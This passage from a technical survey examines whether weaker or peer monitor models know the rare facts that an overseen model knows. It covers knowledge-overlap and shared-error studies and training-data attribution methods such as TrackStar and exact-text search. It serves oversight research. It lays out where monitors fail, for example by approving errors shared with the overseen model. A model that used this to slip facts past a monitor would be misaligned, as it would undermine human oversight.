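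Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts from PopQA, measuring popularity by page views. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models reached 60% accuracy at lower popularity, though the size of the effect varied between families.

### Popularity and model size in other tests

The knowledge gap between older models was larger for popular subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* compared GPT-3 with a 20-billion-parameter model from the GPT-Neo family. Over all of PopQA, GPT-3 answered 35% of questions correctly and the smaller model 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 scored 19%, the 20-billion-parameter model 16%, and a 6-billion-parameter model 15%. Neither of the two larger models knew many of the rare facts, and some of their correct answers were probably guesses, so their scores could differ only a little.

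In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity, instead of answering specific questions. They measured recall, the share of facts in a reference collection that the model's list covered. To study popularity, they grouped entities by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about each one, and tested three models on 200 entities per group.

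| Wikidata statements about the entity | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5.4 minus Scout | GPT-5.4 divided by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 3.2 |
| 20 to 49 | 0.285 | 0.277 | 0.059 | 0.226 | 4.8 |
| 50 or more | 0.387 | 0.362 | 0.081 | 0.306 | 4.8 |

The difference in score between GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout nearly doubles from the least to the most popular group of entities. An S-shaped curve predicts this when both scores are below 0.5, because the whole range is then rarer than the point where the difference peaks. The curve also predicts that the ratio of the scores should be highest for the least popular entities, but it is lowest there.

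Scout's low recall makes the ratio unreliable. Each figure is based on a sample of 1,000 facts, so sampling error could explain why Scout did slightly better on the least popular group than on the middle one. In a comparable experiment, Scout also listed only about six facts per entity, while GPT-5.4 listed about 20. With a different prompt, Scout listed 74, and its recall roughly doubled, judging by the precision and combined scores that Giordano and Razniewski report. Its figures in the table therefore partly reflect the length of its lists. Scout also extracted the reference facts from source documents, so they may include too many of the kinds of facts it tends to list.

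Scout is also an unusual small model. It has 109 billion total parameters but scored lower overall than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Statement counts measure how popular a subject is, not how often a fact appears. The results support the prediction that absolute differences can be larger for popular subjects, but they provide no evidence for the predicted rise in the ratio.

### Missing facts and inaccessible ones

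Under both the signal-to-noise theory and the capacity explanation, models fail on rare facts because of a limit on what they can store. The experiment by Calderon and colleagues suggests that this limit applies mainly to small models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from memory fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Small models also lacked many more rare facts than popular ones.

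The share of facts that Gemini-3-Pro had in memory was only five percentage points higher for the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages than for the least-visited fifth, but its direct recall of those stored facts was 21 points higher. Giving the model time to reason raised recall by 20 points for the rare facts and 11 points for the popular ones.

A small monitor may therefore lack rare facts altogether, whereas a frontier monitor may have them in memory but fail to retrieve them. Letting a frontier monitor reason before it gives a verdict could close part of the gap without making the model larger. But reasoning doesn't always help. In Smith and colleagues' results, it raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered that of the 14B version from 0.23 to 0.17 and that of the 32B version from 0.29 to 0.21.

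Even exact recall figures for each model would leave the knowledge gap between similar models uncertain. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 have nearly equal recall in all three popularity groups. If their knowledge of the least popular entities overlapped only by chance, DeepSeek would miss 74% of the reference facts that GPT-5.4 listed. With the greatest possible overlap, it would miss none.

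## Which models know the same obscure facts

Measuring how much two similar models' knowledge overlaps requires asking both the same questions. Li did this with 201 models from 27 developers, in a test published in April 2026 and later revised. The results show what knowledge a monitor lacks because it is smaller than the model it oversees, and what it still lacks when the two are equally strong.

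### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 questions. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the easier ones, and 557 come from the database Wikidata, many of them about founding years. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models, ordered from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question goes in the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds the questions that all six missed. For example, the capital of Norway is in tier 1, the founding year of Eliot, Maine, is in tier 5, and the country that contains Tadekho Hill is in tier 7.

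The tiers therefore rank facts by which models know them, and only indirectly by how many documents state them. They loosely follow obscurity, as the median computer scientist has 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7. The boundaries are blurry. As the tier 2 landmark, Qwen 2.5 7B should have scored zero on tier 3, but it scored 31% in the final results.

The first version of the test had serious flaws. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, whose names often belonged to several people. They also found an undisclosed scoring rule that inflated small models' scores. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without review. The revised version drops 89 questions and scores models by how much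 they get right, with half credit for some answers about researchers. All the results below come from that version.

### A monitor ten times smaller

For each tier, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models and calculated how much accuracy rises when a model is ten times larger. The same figure is the accuracy lost by using a monitor a tenth the size of the model it oversees. The table shows these averages alongside the results for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the smallest possible share of the 70B model's correct answers that the 8B model missed.

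| Tier | First landmark to know the answer | Gain per tenfold size (points) | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Missing from the 8B model, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 | 99% | 96% | 3% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 | 81% | 51% | 37% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 | 57% | 26% | 54% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 22.4 | 22% | 3% | 86% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
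| 7 | None | 2.2 | 2% | 1% | 50% |

The loss in points is largest in the middle tiers, but the missing share rises through tier 5. The shares after tier 5 mean little because the 70B model got only about ten questions right in tier 6 and four in tier 7.

The lines are steepest for the middle tiers largely because of how the tiers are defined, and any set of facts sorted this way would show the same pattern. A tier 4 question is one that a 32B model missed and a 235B model answered, so accuracy has to climb somewhere around those sizes. The 93 open models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, which covers the whole climb for the middle tiers but only the end of it for tier 1 and the beginning for tier 6.

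The gap between two models peaks at rarer topics when both are stronger. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 5 points on tier 4, 23 on tier 5, 33 on tier 6 and 7 on tier 7. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but the shift fits the earlier formula, in which the peak moves towards rarer topics as both models grow.

A small monitor doesn't make up for its size by being newer. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, an increase Li could not distinguish from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC tested this claim in several ways on the first version of the data, and it held up each time.

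The test distorts the size of the gap because Li threw out about 15% of candidate questions, those that a smaller landmark answered and a larger one didn't. Li's reason was that such questions are probably ambiguous. Some surely were, and the smaller landmark answered others by luck. But the rule also removes any fact that a small model really knows and a large one doesn't, so it makes small models' knowledge look more like a subset of large models' knowledge than it is.

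The scoring also counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B declined 94% of the tier 5 questions and got 3% right. The older Llama 3 8B, which is the same size, declined about half and got 12% right. In tier 5, the smaller Llama 3.1 model misses at least 86% of the facts the larger one knows, but this minimum falls to about 63% when the two Llama 3 models are compared instead.

### Monitors of equal strength

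For pairs of models, Li looked at the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 and divided the number both got right by the number at least one got right. This ratio, called the *Jaccard similarity*, is 1 when two models know exactly the same facts and 0 when they share none. It was 0.56 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Combined with each model's score, the ratio shows roughly how large the knowledge gap is. GPT-5 got about 248 of the questions right and Opus about 202. To give a ratio of 0.56, they must have shared about 162, leaving 86 that only GPT-5 knew and 40 that only Opus knew. As a monitor for GPT-5, Opus would lack about 35% of the facts that GPT-5 had right. In the opposite arrangement, GPT-5 would lack about 20%. (Half credit and the dropped questions make these counts approximate.)

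If the models' knowledge overlapped only by chance, they would have shared about 125 facts. The *lift*, which is the actual number divided by the number expected by chance, is about 1.3. It is above 1 partly because tier 5 is easier than tier 6 for both models. Chance overlap within each tier would give 141 shared facts. So two leading models from different developers share more rare facts than chance predicts, but far fewer than the 202 they would share if GPT-5 knew everything Opus did.

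Li doesn't split the overlap by tier, but the totals limit how the 86 gaps (questions GPT-5 got right and Opus missed) can be divided. Opus missed 56 questions in tier 5, so at most 56 of GPT-5's 160 correct answers there can be gaps, or 35%. That leaves at least 30 gaps among GPT-5's 88 correct answers in tier 6, or 34%, and more if tier 5 has fewer than 56. The share of GPT-5's knowledge that Opus lacks is therefore at least about as high in tier 6, the more obscure tier, and probably higher.

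Refusals can also look like gaps in knowledge. Opus declined 55% of the tier 6 questions and answered only 16% wrongly, so it may know many of the facts it seemed to miss. Claude Sonnet 4, a more extreme case, declined 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower than that model on the whole test.

### Shared mistakes

A monitor that knows the same facts as the overseen model may also give the same wrong answers. Li measured how often two models gave identical wrong answers to questions they both got wrong, excluding refusals. Across pairs from different developers with at least ten such questions, the median rate was 0.00 and the mean was 0.02. For versions of a model that appear to share weights, the rate was 0.30 or more.

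In the table, GPT-5 is the overseen model. The overlap column is calculated from the Jaccard similarity and the two models' scores, as it was for Opus.

| Monitor | Developer | Share of GPT-5's correct answers it also gets right | Identical wrong answers, out of questions both got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-pro | OpenAI | 93% | 23 of 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 88% | 0 of 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 82% | 5 of 25 |
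| Grok-4 | xAI | 75% | 8 of 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 69% | 0 of 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 (reasoning) | Moonshot | 66% | 7 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 65% | – |

The Google, xAI and Moonshot models are on Li's list of pairs that share unusually many mistakes. The list includes only a small fraction of the about 14,000 pairs of models from different developers. A typical model from another developer would repeat almost none of GPT-5's errors. Some of the high rates may be due to chance, because there are so many pairs and so few questions for each.

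Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and confirms GPT-5's answer only if the two match. GPT-5 gave about 310 answers in these tiers, 248 right and 62 (20%) wrong.

| Monitor | Answers it confirms | Wrong among these | Answers it doesn't confirm | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-pro | 253 | 23 (9%) | 57 | 18 (32%) |
| Grok-4 | 195 | 8 (4%) | 115 | 61 (53%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 218 | 0 | 92 | 30 (33%) |

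GPT-5's sibling, GPT-5-pro, would approve more than a third of GPT-5's errors. Grok-4 would approve far fewer, even though it shares more of GPT-5's mistakes than most outside models do. But when Grok-4 fails to confirm an answer, that answer is right about half the time, so the overseer knows to check it but needs another source to determine which model is right.

GPT-4.1 seems to avoid the trade-off, since it knows most of what GPT-5 knows and repeats none of its errors. OpenAI may have trained the two models separately on much of the same text, so that both learned the same facts but guessed differently when they hadn't learned the answer, though this is speculation. The count of zero repeated errors may also be too low, because the same mistake in different words can count as a different mistake. Nvidia built Nemotron-70B from Llama 3.1 70B, and the two share most of their rare knowledge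 (a Jaccard similarity of 0.81), yet only 1 of their 12 shared errors matched. Li attributes this to later training that changed how Nemotron phrases its answers.

Sturb and LawrenceC raise a related concern about comparing models from different developers. Claude models tend to volunteer the supporting details that earn full credit on the questions about researchers, so their style affects which answers count as correct. This could distort both the overlap and the rate of shared mistakes.

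### Why exam questions give a different result

Two earlier studies found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models, with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The second covered 349 models, usually with nine wrong options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

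More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Many models on the second leaderboard share a base architecture, which could explain some of the agreement there. But Kim and colleagues' regression still predicts about 40% agreement between two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures.

The short list of options explains part of the contrast with Li's median of zero, since two models guessing among hundreds of plausible founding years will seldom pick the same one. But chance can't explain all of the agreement. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is complete agreement, agreement is 0.40 on one leaderboard and 0.34 on the other. Tripling the number of wrong options barely reduced the agreement beyond chance, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear when a question lists no options.

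Besides limiting the possible answers, the options may lead models to the same mistake, since exam writers design wrong answers to be tempting. The subject matter probably contributes too, because an exam question can lead several models into the same misconception or faulty reasoning, while a model that never learned when a provincial museum opened has nothing in particular to mislead it. Neither study separated these explanations by testing models on the same rare facts in both formats.

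Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to real monitoring. They measured the similarity of two models from their multiple-choice answers as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement allows for the models' accuracy. Two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions would agree 52% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 76% gives a similarity of 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

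Goel and colleagues then had 39 models answer 8,707 of the questions in free text, and asked nine judge models to decide whether each answer was correct without seeing a reference solution. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Part of the correlation arises because more accurate models are also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

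So shared errors can mislead a judge even when the answers are free text. But the questions were hard problems from 14 academic fields, not obscure facts, and the similarity scores still came from multiple-choice questions.

A monitor's task also falls between the two formats. The monitor can approve the false year 1889 without coming up with it independently, as long as it finds the year plausible when the overseen model proposes it. Li's near-zero rate therefore probably underestimates how often an outside monitor would approve an error about a rare fact.

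Kim and colleagues also scored each model's answers against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key. This method overrated models weaker than the judge, because it counted shared errors as correct, and underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions the judge had missed. A weak monitor that graded this way would make a stronger model it oversees look less reliable than it is.

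### Which facts models know

An overseer without access to training data might use public information to guess which facts a monitor lacks. Li tested several such signs. For the 345 computer scientists, citation counts correlated at 0.58 with the share of models that recognised the person. Citation counts and the h-index, another measure of academic influence, together explained only about 35% of the variation in that share. Researchers with fewer than 100 citations were almost always unknown, but nearly a third of those with more than 10,000 were also unknown to most models.

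Whether models recognise a researcher seems to depend more on what people write about their work than on formal citations. Specialists in programming languages had fewer citations on average than specialists in computer architecture (2,596 against 3,151), but models recognised them more than twice as often. Li suggests that tutorials, course notes and software documentation make the difference, though the study didn't measure these directly. Some of the unexplained variation also comes from errors in the citation data. In a closer look at 20 researchers, four systems researchers appeared to be highly cited but little known, but for three of them the citations belonged to other people with the same name.

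For places and institutions, page views on English Wikipedia were a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 in a subset of 78 questions. But popularity predicts some kinds of fact better than others. The table groups entities by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover them and shows the average share of models that answered correctly.

| Language editions | Name questions | Founding-year questions | Difference (points) |
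|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% | 4 |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% | 26 |

Every page about a famous bridge repeats its name, but few give the year it opened. The most prominent group has only 39 questions, and the test contains few easy questions from Wikidata, so the drop from 53% to 47% may not be real. The widening gap between names and years is more convincing and is direct evidence that a subject's popularity is a poor guide to how often a particular fact about it appears.

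How well models know a founding year also depends on the kind of institution. At the same level of coverage, models knew the founding years of journals about 20 points better than expected, those of museums 10 points worse, and those of towns and other places 31 points worse. Error rates reached 37% to 47% on questions about years, compared with under 1% for capitals, because a model that doesn't decline to answer can give any plausible year. When such a model checks a date it never learned, it may reject the right year in favor of its own wrong guess.

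## Tracing recalled facts to training documents

A document count can show that a corpus pairs the provincial museum with 1887 thirty-five times, but not whether those documents caused a particular model to answer "1887". *Data attribution* methods look for the training documents that led a model to give a particular answer, usually by using the model's parameters as well as its training text. An overseer could use these methods to learn where the overseen model got a fact, and might also hope to learn whether the monitor could know it.

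### Influence and attribution

The *influence* of a document is the change in a model's output that would follow from removing the document and training again. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, write it as

influence = f(θ without the document) − f(θ),

where θ stands for the trained parameters and f is the output of interest, such as the probability of "1887". Training is partly random, so the definition covers many possible training runs. If the document helped the model towards 1887, removing it lowers the probability and the result is negative.

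*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses *attribution* in a narrow sense, to mean finding documents that state the fact. A person can check an attribution by reading the document, without running a model.

The training documents that most influence a model's answer don't always state the fact. Chang and colleagues' model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the training passage with the highest estimated influence was a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the answer may be a guess based on associations between names and nationalities. A document can also state a fact but have little influence because many others state it too. If a thousand documents give Dante's birthplace, removing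 any one of them changes almost nothing.

The difference between guessing from a name and recalling a fact matters for oversight, because a monitor that was never trained on text about Shumye could make the same guess.

### How TrackStar ranks passages

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate influence from a finished model. Earlier work on models with billions of parameters had searched only a sample of the training text, for fewer than 100 answers. Chang and colleagues searched all of it for 5,415 facts. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on English C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and traced the facts with a method called TrackStar:

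1. **Gradients.** A *gradient* lists how much a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error on a text. TrackStar computes one for every passage and one for every query. For the query "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", only the error on "USA" counts.
2. **Rescaling.** Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text. TrackStar divides each entry by its typical size so that these parameters don't dominate.
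3. **Projection.** Storing billions of numbers per passage is impractical. Multiplying by a random matrix compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are to one another.
4. **Discounting.** Wording such as "is located in the following country" pushes many queries' gradients in the same direction. TrackStar reduces the weight of these shared directions.
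5. **Normalisation.** TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length.
6. **Search.** It multiplies the query's numbers by each passage's numbers, adds up the results, and ranks all 365 million passages by the total.

The method works because training moves a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. If a passage and a query have similar gradients, training on the passage also makes the query's answer more likely.

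A small example shows why normalisation matters. Suppose gradients had only two entries and the query's gradient was (0.6, 0.8). A short passage about the college has the gradient (3, 4), and a long irrelevant one has (40, 0). Their raw scores are 5 and 24, so the irrelevant passage ranks first. After normalisation, the scores are 1 and 0.6, and the passage about the college ranks first.

### Gradients against keyword search

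Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with Gecko, an embedding model, and BM25, a standard keyword search that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. A separate model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact.

The *mean reciprocal rank* in the table is the average of a score given to each fact. The score is 1 if the first search result states the fact, ½ if the second result is the first to state it, and so on. Chang and colleagues measured a retrieved passage's influence by giving the finished model one extra training step on it and recording the change in the probability of the answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages.

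| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without discounting | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar without discounting or normalisation | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found changed the model more. BM25's advantage at finding passages that state the fact shrank as models grew and trained for longer, but it didn't disappear.

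The influence test favours gradient methods because its extra training step updates the parameters with the same gradient that TrackStar uses to rank passages. The test also measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage, whereas influence is defined as the effect of removing a passage from the original training. If the model learned a fact from a passage much earlier, training on that passage again may have little effect. Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate for one kind of change doesn't justify conclusions about another.

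To check the year 1887, an overseer needs a document to read. Keyword search is better for finding one, and it takes less compute.

### When the words no longer match

BM25 depends on shared words, so it has an advantage in tests where the query and the documents use the same names. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) removed much of this advantage by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The altered documents stated a consistent false fact. The table shows the share of supporting documents that each method placed in its top 50.

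| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Similarity of normalised gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Similarity of raw gradients | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that data attribution consistently beats the simpler methods. Normalised gradients do beat BM25 on all three models, but raw gradients do worse than BM25 on the largest model. On that model, comparing hidden states, which does not estimate influence, ties with the best gradient method. Much of the improvement over BM25 may therefore come from comparing meanings instead of words. Two other influence methods were too computationally demanding to run on the 8B model.

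### Why gradients miss the right document

Researchers can seldom tell which documents in real training text taught a model a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts. The model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value in one task, and arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues in another. No earlier document could have taught it these facts, so the true sources were known. *DataDignity* (2026) uses a similar design, with fabricated encyclopedia articles.

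Yu, Wang and colleagues varied one property at a time, including the number of documents per fact and the presence of distractors, which imitate the query's wording but concern a different function. Most gradient methods did poorly throughout. BM25 did well because the function names and rule words were distinctive.

They traced much of the failure to two causes. Usually only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and averaging over the whole document drowns them out. In addition, the standard measure of error gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If the model gives a token probability p, then

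standard gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient,

where the log-odds are log[p / (1 − p)]. For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The better a model has learned the key word, the fainter the trace it leaves.

Correcting both problems made a large difference. The table shows the share of true sources that one simple gradient method recovered when each function had 50 documents and distractors were present.

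| Tokens counted in each document | Standard gradient | Log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest-scoring | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six methods, the two corrections together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Yu, Wang and colleagues also ran a retraining test, which is closer to the definition of influence. They used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark described in *TRAK* (2023), in which researchers fine-tune a model on Wikipedia abstracts and select the facts that it gets right only afterwards. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with the uncorrected TRAK method and by 40% with the log-odds correction. It fell by 30% with EK-FAC, another influence method, and by 46% when they applied both corrections to it. These results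 show that gradients can identify documents a model depends on, but the test covered only facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning.

### Following the whole training run

*Trajectory-based* methods can also recover faint traces. They follow the training run and estimate how leaving out an example at one step would have changed every later step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by leaving out examples and repeating the rest of the training.

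Existing methods for estimating influence were designed for plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum over from earlier steps. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true influence from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at a moderate learning rate. For Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

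In smaller networks trained on images of digits, the remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. Pretraining a large model takes far more steps than these experiments did. If the pattern holds in pretraining, the estimates would be least reliable for a museum page that appeared early in training.

### Are rare facts easier to trace?

Rare facts might be easier to trace because fewer documents share the credit for them. The experiment with invented functions supports this. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Random guessing would score 2% in both cases, because Yu, Wang and colleagues used 50 facts and, for each one, checked only as many top results as there were true sources.

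Chang and colleagues' results on web text seem to show the opposite. When 100 to 1,000 passages mentioned a fact, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated it. For rarer facts, TrackStar returned more partial matches, such as a passage about someone with the same first name. The share of passages that stated the fact also dropped for facts with more than 10,000 mentions, perhaps because the model had learned them so early that little gradient remained.

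However, when only three passages state a fact, they can fill at most three of the top ten places, which limits the score for the rarest facts. Chang and colleagues also traced the correct answer even when the model didn't know it, which was the case for 1,592 of the 5,415 facts. A model is less likely to have learned a rare fact, and if it never learned the fact, it has no memory to trace.

The two results are therefore compatible. Once a model has learned a rare fact, its source may be easier to find than any one of the many sources of a common fact. No experiment here tests this directly. A direct test would have to trace only the rare facts that a model demonstrably recalls from its original training.

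### Searching for exact text

An overseer can find where a phrase occurs in the training data without computing gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's response and its full training data, which for OLMo-2-32B is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system looks up phrases in a sorted index of the data, keeps the longer and more unusual matches, and shows up to ten documents for each. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user could open documents containing those words.

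Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the response or even support it. The words "opened in 1887" could match pages about dozens of other museums. Exact search can also miss the true source if its wording differs from the response. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code left only short matches shared by many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first. If only three documents state a fact and all phrase it differently from the model, exact search could miss all three.

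*QuCo-RAG* uses a looser search that could serve as an automatic warning. It flags a sentence if the two names in a claim never occur near each other in the corpus. In a sample of wrong answers, this caught 47–52% of the false sentences. Most of those it missed contained names that do occur together but in a different relationship. Also requiring the exact phrase to appear raised detection to 77–81%.

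The analysis sampled only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the warning would flag true claims. False alarms are likely for rare facts, particularly with the stricter check, because a true statement about an obscure museum may never have appeared in the training documents in those exact words.

### Predicting recall from the corpus

Corpus searches can also help to predict what a model will know before anyone questions it. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) improves on simple counts by considering how common the subject and the answer are separately. It calculates

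I = P(s, o) × log[P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))],

where P(s) and P(o) are the shares of paragraphs that contain the subject and the answer, and P(s, o) is the share that contain both.

Suppose a corpus has a billion paragraphs, and a million of them contain "1887". A provincial museum appears in 40 paragraphs, 35 of which contain that year. A famous museum appears in 20,000, and also shares 35 with the year. The provincial museum's value of I is about 12 times higher because the year appears in a much larger share of its paragraphs. By this measure, a model should find the provincial museum's year easier to recall than the famous one's.

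The full metric rescales this value and adjusts it for model size. In tests on 12,468 facts and four models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, it explained 84–86% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68–75% for simple counts. These figures are for groups of facts with similar scores. For individual facts, its predictions were typically off by 21 to 24 percentage points (root-mean-square error), only slightly better than the 24 to 26 points for simple counts.

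Cruder text statistics predict even less. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted how often short word sequences from questions and answers appeared in a model's 1.3 trillion training tokens. On open factual questions, the counts for the question predicted whether the model's answer was right with an AUC of about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor. On TriviaQA, giving a small neural network the counts as well as that probability raised its accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.1%.

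Whether any training document states the fact is more informative. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied small models trained on an open corpus of 97 million web documents. For each question, they retrieved 100 documents by keyword, kept those containing the answer, and had another model check whether the text answered the question. A model with 1.9 billion parameters got 19.6% of questions right on one dataset and 11.4% on another when this search found a supporting document, compared with 0.8% and 1.5% when it found none. Among supported questions, accuracy was more than twice as high for those with more than 50 supporting documents as for those with 1 to 5.

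### Three documents in one corpus, none in the other

Suppose three directory pages in the overseen model's corpus give 1887 as the year the provincial museum opened, and no document in the monitor's corpus does. The overseen model answers "1887".

A keyword search of the overseen model's training corpus for the museum's name should find the directory pages. The overseer can then compare the year listed there with the model's answer, without knowing the right year in advance or relying on the monitor's memory. If the model had answered "1889", the search would have exposed the conflict. A match doesn't prove that the directory is right, and three copies of the same mistake would make a wrong answer look well supported.

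To find out what the monitor knows, the overseer also has to search the monitor's training corpus. Finding nothing there suggests that the monitor can't recall the year, although the search may have missed a paraphrase or a page in another language.

Running TrackStar on the monitor would not replace this search. TrackStar ranks passages even for a fact the model never learned, so someone must still check whether the top passages state the fact. Chang and colleagues traced their model's wrong answers and found that 28.5% had a passage in the top ten that appeared to state the answer the model gave. Many of these answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais.

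Comparing the two corpora doesn't show which facts the overseen model knows. Suppose 100 museums like this one each had three documents in the overseen model's corpus and none in the monitor's. If the models resembled the 1.9-billion-parameter model in *NanoKnow*, the overseen model might recall ten of the founding years and the monitor one. From the comparison, the overseer would correctly conclude in 99 cases that the monitor doesn't know the year, but couldn't tell which ten years the overseen model knows. A self-probe might help identify them.

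### Cost and access

Text searches take little enough compute to run on individual answers once someone has built the index. Gradient searches need far more storage for the same amount of text.

| Method | Training text searched | Storage | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QuCo-RAG* (counts of names) | About 4 trillion tokens | 28 TB | Milliseconds per count |
| OLMoTrace (exact matches) | 4.6 trillion tokens | 40 TB of disks | 4.5 seconds per response |
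| TrackStar (gradients) | 160 billion tokens | 87 TB | – |

Neither text search needs a graphics processor. At the same storage per token, a TrackStar index of OLMo's training data would take about 2,500 TB. Searching without an index takes a lot of computing time. The study of 12,468 facts used 600 processors for about a week, or roughly eight processor-hours per fact.

Access is a harder problem than computation. Gradient methods need the model's parameters as well as its training data, so an outside overseer can't apply them to most commercial models. A text search can use an open corpus instead. Using counts from OLMo-2's corpus, *QuCo-RAG* raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy on one set of questions 8.7 points above the best alternative. But as with document counts, using the same substitute corpus for both models can't reveal a case like the museum's, where only one model's corpus contains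 the fact.

A developer that uses one of its own models to monitor another can search the training data of both. But the two models probably share much of that data, so cases where the monitor lacks a rare fact that the other model knows should be less common. These cases are more likely when the models come from different developers, and then neither developer can normally search the other's data.

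## Judges given and denied the source text

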